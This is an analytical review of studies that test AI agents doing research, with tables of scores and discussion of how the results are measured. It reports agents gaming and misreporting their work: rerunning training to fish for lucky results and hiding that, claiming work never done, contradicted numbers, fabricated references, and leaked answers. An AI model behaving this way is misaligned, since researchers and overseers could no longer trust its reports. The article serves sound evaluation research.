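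The agents' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When progress stalled, both models repeated almost identical training runs until a run got a lucky score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's write-up left out its own. Both write-ups described in detail new mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. According to Owen and Bye, the write-ups were not directly untrue. A reviewer who checked each sentence against the logs could therefore have passed them.

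Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it did not mention. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. In a separate test, Fable 5 received the paper's text and still fell short of the published score, so knowing the idea was evidently not enough to match it. The reruns also show how quickly such a task becomes outdated, because it can test invention only with models that have never seen the answer.

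The 15% is the best effort on a single task, so a typical attempt may have done worse. The human result, SDPO, is also a best effort. It worked well enough to publish, and nobody knows how many human projects with similar resources produced nothing. If ten research teams each received the same baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours, their average could also be far below 100%. In InnovationEval, these agents did not match a successful paper, which is harder than matching a typical researcher.

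### One win in 15 runs

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) applied the same approach to five conference papers from 2025. It kept each paper's data, evaluation code and baselines but removed the new method. An agent running on GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. The table shows one of the main metrics for each task (higher is better).

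| Task | Average of three runs | Best of three | Strongest baseline | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new image classes without forgetting old ones | 30.75 | 80.42 | 86.75 | 88.01 |
| Splitting materials-science text into tokens | 13.95 | 41.85 | 84.40 | 85.35 |
| Matching images to captions | 37.42 | 58.95 | 60.65 | 63.35 |
| Explaining predictions about time series | 0.329 | 0.589 | 0.448 | 0.463 |
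| Reusing past experience in reinforcement learning | 580 | 1,407 | 3,395 | 4,102 |

Only one of the 15 runs beat the strongest baseline on its main task. That run, on time series, also beat the published method on the metric shown. But on a second version of this metric, it scored 0.525, below both the baseline (0.573) and the published method (0.602). The 11.5% improvement that Garikaparthi and colleagues report is the average of a 31% gain on the first metric and an 8% loss on the second.

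This agent's best runs scored much higher than its typical ones. Its other two time-series runs averaged about 0.20, less than half the baseline. Across all five tasks, the agent's score was 76% of the published method's in the best of three runs and 39% on average. The best-of-three figure may matter to someone who can run the agent three times and reliably pick the winner, but someone who plans to start one run and trust the result needs the average.

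The average can also mislead. In the tokenization task, the average of 13.95 comes from one run that scored 41.85 and two that produced no valid result and were counted as zero. With only three runs, listing every score takes hardly more space than giving the average and the best.

Both percentages overstate the agent's performance because they divide its score by the published score without first subtracting the baseline from each. In the task about learning new image classes, the agent's best accuracy was 91% of the published method's, but the baseline's was 99%. On InnovationEval's scale, the agent's share of the gain would be (80.42 − 86.75) / (88.01 − 86.75), or about −5, meaning that its best attempt lost about five times as much accuracy as the published method gained.

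Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested whether the agent lacked ideas or the ability to carry them out. They gave it a short description of the hidden method, without code or settings. Runs with this hint still did not beat the baselines, so they concluded that execution was the larger problem. In the task on new image classes, for example, the run with the hint scored slightly below the best run without it.

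A single hinted run should really be compared with the average run, however. On that comparison, the hint went with higher scores in three of the five tasks:

| Task | Average without a hint | One run with a hint |
|---|---|---|
| New image classes | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Tokenization | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Image matching | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Time series | 0.64 | no valid result |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.14 | 0.02 |

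Each score is a fraction of the published method's score. The hint may have helped the agent avoid very bad runs without raising its best result, although one run per task is too few to be sure. The reinforcement learning run clearly failed in execution. The agent described the method correctly, but its program never generated any artificial experience, which the method needs.

More time did not help either. Scores usually levelled off after about nine hours, and another 12 hours and $10 for the best run of each task brought no improvement. After reading the logs, the researchers listed seven recurring problems:

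| Failure mode | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Built on a method without first checking that it worked or reproducing the baseline |
| Shortsighted tuning | Kept adjusting settings when the approach itself needed to change |
| Experiments that cannot be compared | Changed several things at once, or changed the evaluation between runs |
| Impatience | Kept patching the first approach that ran instead of trying another |
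| Poor use of time | Started expensive runs before testing the code, or left no time for grading |
| Confusion over parallel experiments | Lost track of what it had tried and what was still running |
| Limited context | Made more mistakes as the history grew, and lost important details in summaries |

The table describes individual cases but, unlike Fei and colleagues' taxonomy, gives no frequencies. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, checked a log at least six times over eight hours while waiting for a program that had crashed. It noticed that the log had stopped updating but guessed that the output was delayed. Another agent described its pipeline as "in strong state" when it was scoring about 17 against a baseline of 3,395. In more than 20 attempts at learning new image classes, agents gave their methods different names but always combined the same two techniques.

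### Follow-up papers with conditions set in advance

*Into the Unknown* gives agents 15 research problems with no hidden answer. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed them as follow-ups to their own papers, and to their knowledge nobody had published any of them. About half are exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate, so the agent has no single metric to improve. The scientists also wrote down what a good follow-up would have to establish, and the agents saw these conditions before they started. Setting the conditions in advance prevents graders from adjusting their standards to the papers they receive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by contrast, the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers graded the agents' attempts only afterwards.

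A submission consists of a paper, its code and its logs, and has to pass three checks:

- **Integrity.** The paper's claims agree with the code and logs.
- **Completeness.** The agent has supplied every required file and record.
- **Sufficiency.** The work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

Each of the three checks is a list of specific questions, and a submission is valid only if it passes every question on every list. Nine agents each wrote one paper per problem, which took 1,943 hours in total. None of the 135 submissions was valid. Of these, 114 failed the integrity check, and only one was complete.

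| Model | Papers that passed integrity (of 15) | Integrity questions passed | Other questions passed | Papers that missed a scientific target (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 83.6% | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.7% | 51.8% | 11 |
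| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 11 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 10 |

The zero is partly a result of the all-or-nothing rule. If an agent had an independent 84% chance of passing each of 30 questions, it would pass all 30 in only about 0.5% of papers. Much of the incompleteness was also in the records. In 128 submissions, required files such as a dated plan or the logs for each random seed were missing or inadequate. Many human papers might also fail such a check, but there are no human follow-ups to compare because nobody had pursued these research questions. Under a looser rule that requires passing 90% of the questions on a list, four of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers met the scientists' conditions for success.

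The integrity failures are harder to excuse. In 90 submissions, the method described in the paper did not match the code. Reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and 68 claimed work the agent had not done. Some of these errors came from weak checking. For example, Fable 5 planned to test four groups of functions at two settings, but its launch script covered only one setting. Its completeness check used the script's list instead of the original plan, so it reported 41 of 41 runs finished even though four planned experiments were missing.

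The three models at the top of the table were much more honest than the others, but only somewhat better at reaching the scientific targets. They missed a target in 24 of their 45 papers (53%), compared with 59 of 90 (66%) for the other six. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra each missed a scientific target in nine papers, although numbers contradicted the evidence in 12 of Opus's papers and none of Astra's. The counts may understate Astra's progress if its papers openly reported failures that another agent would have hidden. But the judge was also GPT-6 Astra, so it may have overlooked errors that it tends to make itself. A second judge from another company would be a useful check on the top models' results.

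### Why a reviewer needs the code and logs

These results suggest measuring claim accuracy separately from the score:

claim accuracy = checked claims that the code, logs and data support / all checked claims.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a reviewer can misjudge research by reading only the paper. In its ResearchArena, three coding agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 in all. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated system, scored the papers from the text alone. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to the code and results, and the researchers themselves inspected the papers and files.

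| Agent | Score from the text alone | Score with code and results | Papers whose results or settings did not match the files | Papers with fabricated references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

Judging from the text alone, an automated reviewer gave Claude Code's papers an average score between those of human papers that ICLR, a leading conference, had rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59). This is weak evidence of the papers' quality because the automated reviewer scored accepted papers only 0.25 points above rejected ones, while human reviewers had scored them 1.52 points higher. Given the spread of the automated reviewer's scores, a randomly chosen accepted paper would outscore a rejected one only about 60% of the time.

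Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09 when reviewers had access to the files. Codex wrote narrower papers, many of them pilot studies, but its numbers could usually be trusted. The drop in scores does not measure the effect of the files alone, because the reviewers and their instructions changed too. Giving the same reviewer each paper with and without its files would isolate that effect. The human inspection is stronger evidence, because a number in the paper either matches the results file or doesn't. The researchers concluded that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a top conference.

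*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a reviewer that reads the PDF five times and combines the five reviews. This reduces random disagreement, but it cannot reveal that an experiment was never run, because all five reviews are based on the same PDF.

A submission can also draw a wrong conclusion from correct numbers or attribute them to the wrong experiment. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) uses the 135 *Into the Unknown* submissions to study misattributed numbers. A measure of claim accuracy should therefore count numbers, descriptions of methods and conclusions separately. It should also list important omissions, because Sol's unmentioned reruns would not lower the share of supported claims.

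### Careful checks and few new ideas

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, describes the largest collection of agent research so far (discussed in Maier, 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*). Over twelve weeks, agents from 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies, most of them about language models with at most 14 billion parameters. People supplied the topics, hardware and budgets. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

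The agents were good at checking numbers. Their audits recomputed headline results from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims. An agent that edited a journal read the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious flaw in each, including a script that replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent found leaked answers in its own submission and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

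Agents that read only the text did badly at the same job. They found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. Another agent wrote and ran programs to test 276 criticisms. In these tests, 77 of the 156 major criticisms (49%) overturned the paper's main conclusion, compared with 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%).

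Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% misinterpreted the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect, a conclusion that can be wrong even when all the reported numbers are correct.

Ahmad and colleagues compared the agents' ideas with human work in two ways, and got very different gaps:

| Comparison | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of 202 studies and 202 matched preprints, on a 10-point scale | 0.39 points lower | 0.39 points higher |
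| Continual-learning studies that introduced something new, such as a method or benchmark | 20% of 125 | 90% of 166 |
| Continual-learning studies with a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

Two language models judged the first comparison from the text alone, and they also rated the agents about two points higher for rigour. These ratings are weak evidence because all 21 text-only judge configurations in the same project failed a basic test with scrambled text.

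The second comparison uses more concrete criteria, but the human papers had all been accepted by major conferences, which favour new methods. The agents' studies were not selected this way, and many only set out to diagnose a problem. Unselected human preprints on continual learning would be a fairer comparison. The true gap in new ideas is probably smaller than the measured one (20% for agents, 90% for humans), though selection would have to be extremely strong to explain all of it.

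### Agents against 28 researchers

The best result for agents comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner at Anthropic. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each method could train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.

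For each of three to five safety tests, the evaluator calculated

closed fraction = (score − untrained model's score) / (perfect score − untrained model's score),

and combined the fractions with a geometric mean. For two tests with closed fractions of 0.81 and 0.01, this gives √(0.81 × 0.01) = 0.09, while an ordinary average would give 0.41. An agent therefore cannot do well by fixing one test and neglecting the other.

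For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20%. The top method for each of the ten behaviours also improved results on a held-out test, and the methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger.

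The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, however, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner say they do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 methods, while the researchers submitted 30 ideas, about four per behaviour. The best of 150 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four about 1.0, so the agents could have won without having better ideas on average. Being able to try 150 methods cheaply is still a real advantage, and the held-out gains suggest the winners were not just lucky. Comparing the agents' first proposals with the human ideas would better show how good a typical idea is.

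The winning methods may also make models worse at following instructions. Scores on a test of this skill fell for all ten methods, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop passed the study's check, which rejects only drops of roughly 11 to 13 points or more. It is unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance, even though some of the comparisons share a starting model.

In a further test, 30 runs that began from a human idea did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction. This suggests that the agents did not need help finding a starting point on these problems. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, from an earlier Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The agents reached 0.97 on a scale where 1 means matching a model trained on correct labels. Anthropic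 reports that the 800 hours of agent work cost about $18,000.

### A clear metric, cheap trials or a better model?

| Study | Score visible during the work? | Attempts | Human work for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ten behaviours | Yes | About 150 per behaviour | Untested ideas from up to eight hours' work | Agents ahead on 7 of 7 |
| ResearchGym | Yes | About 8 per run | Baselines and methods from published papers | 1 of 15 runs beat the baseline |
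| InnovationEval | Yes | As many as 3,000 GPU-hours allowed | A published method | 15% of its gain |
| *Into the Unknown* | Often no single score | One paper per problem | Conditions that scientists wrote | 0 of 135 valid |

A clear metric cannot be the whole explanation, because agents had one in ResearchGym and InnovationEval and still did poorly. But it does make honest results easier to obtain. Claude Opus 4.8 was used in both Anthropic's study and *Into the Unknown*. In Anthropic's study, a monitor compared each method's description with its code before training, and a separate evaluator calculated the scores. Anthropic's researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), most of them reruns hoping for a lucky score, as in InnovationEval. In *Into the Unknown*, the model reported its own results, and all 15 of its papers failed the integrity check. The two studies define misconduct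 differently, but a gap this large suggests that the system around the model matters a great deal.

Running trials that needed few resources probably helped too. The Anthropic agents could discard more than a hundred poor methods, while the ResearchGym agent made about eight attempts per run. But giving the ResearchGym agent more time did not help, perhaps because it continued with a long and cluttered history. Anthropic's agents began every attempt in a fresh session with a short record of earlier ones.

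Anthropic's agents may have succeeded where those in ResearchGym and InnovationEval failed mainly because they faced an easier comparison. They started from small models with plenty of room for improvement and competed with ideas that nobody had been able to refine. The agents in ResearchGym and InnovationEval started from strong methods and competed with finished papers.

Better models would help, but it is unclear how much. Most of the ResearchGym results come from GPT-5, a 2025 model. Using GPT-5.2 in Codex, with twice the time and money per run, raised the average from 39% to 62% of the published scores. Results from retesting the newest models on the same papers would be hard to interpret, because the models may have learned the hidden methods in training, as happened in InnovationEval. *Into the Unknown* avoids this problem for now, and its results show that models differ greatly in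 honesty but much less in meeting scientific targets.

The difference between the settings matters especially for safety research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automating this research could lead people to believe a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Anthropic's result provides little evidence about that risk, because its agents worked on failures that tests can already measure.

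Researchers could separate the explanations by keeping Opus 4.8 and one of the ten behaviours fixed and changing one condition at a time. They could hide the scores, allow eight attempts instead of 150, or start from the best published method instead of an untrained model. To complete the comparison, they could let the human researchers test and revise their ideas on the same GPUs.
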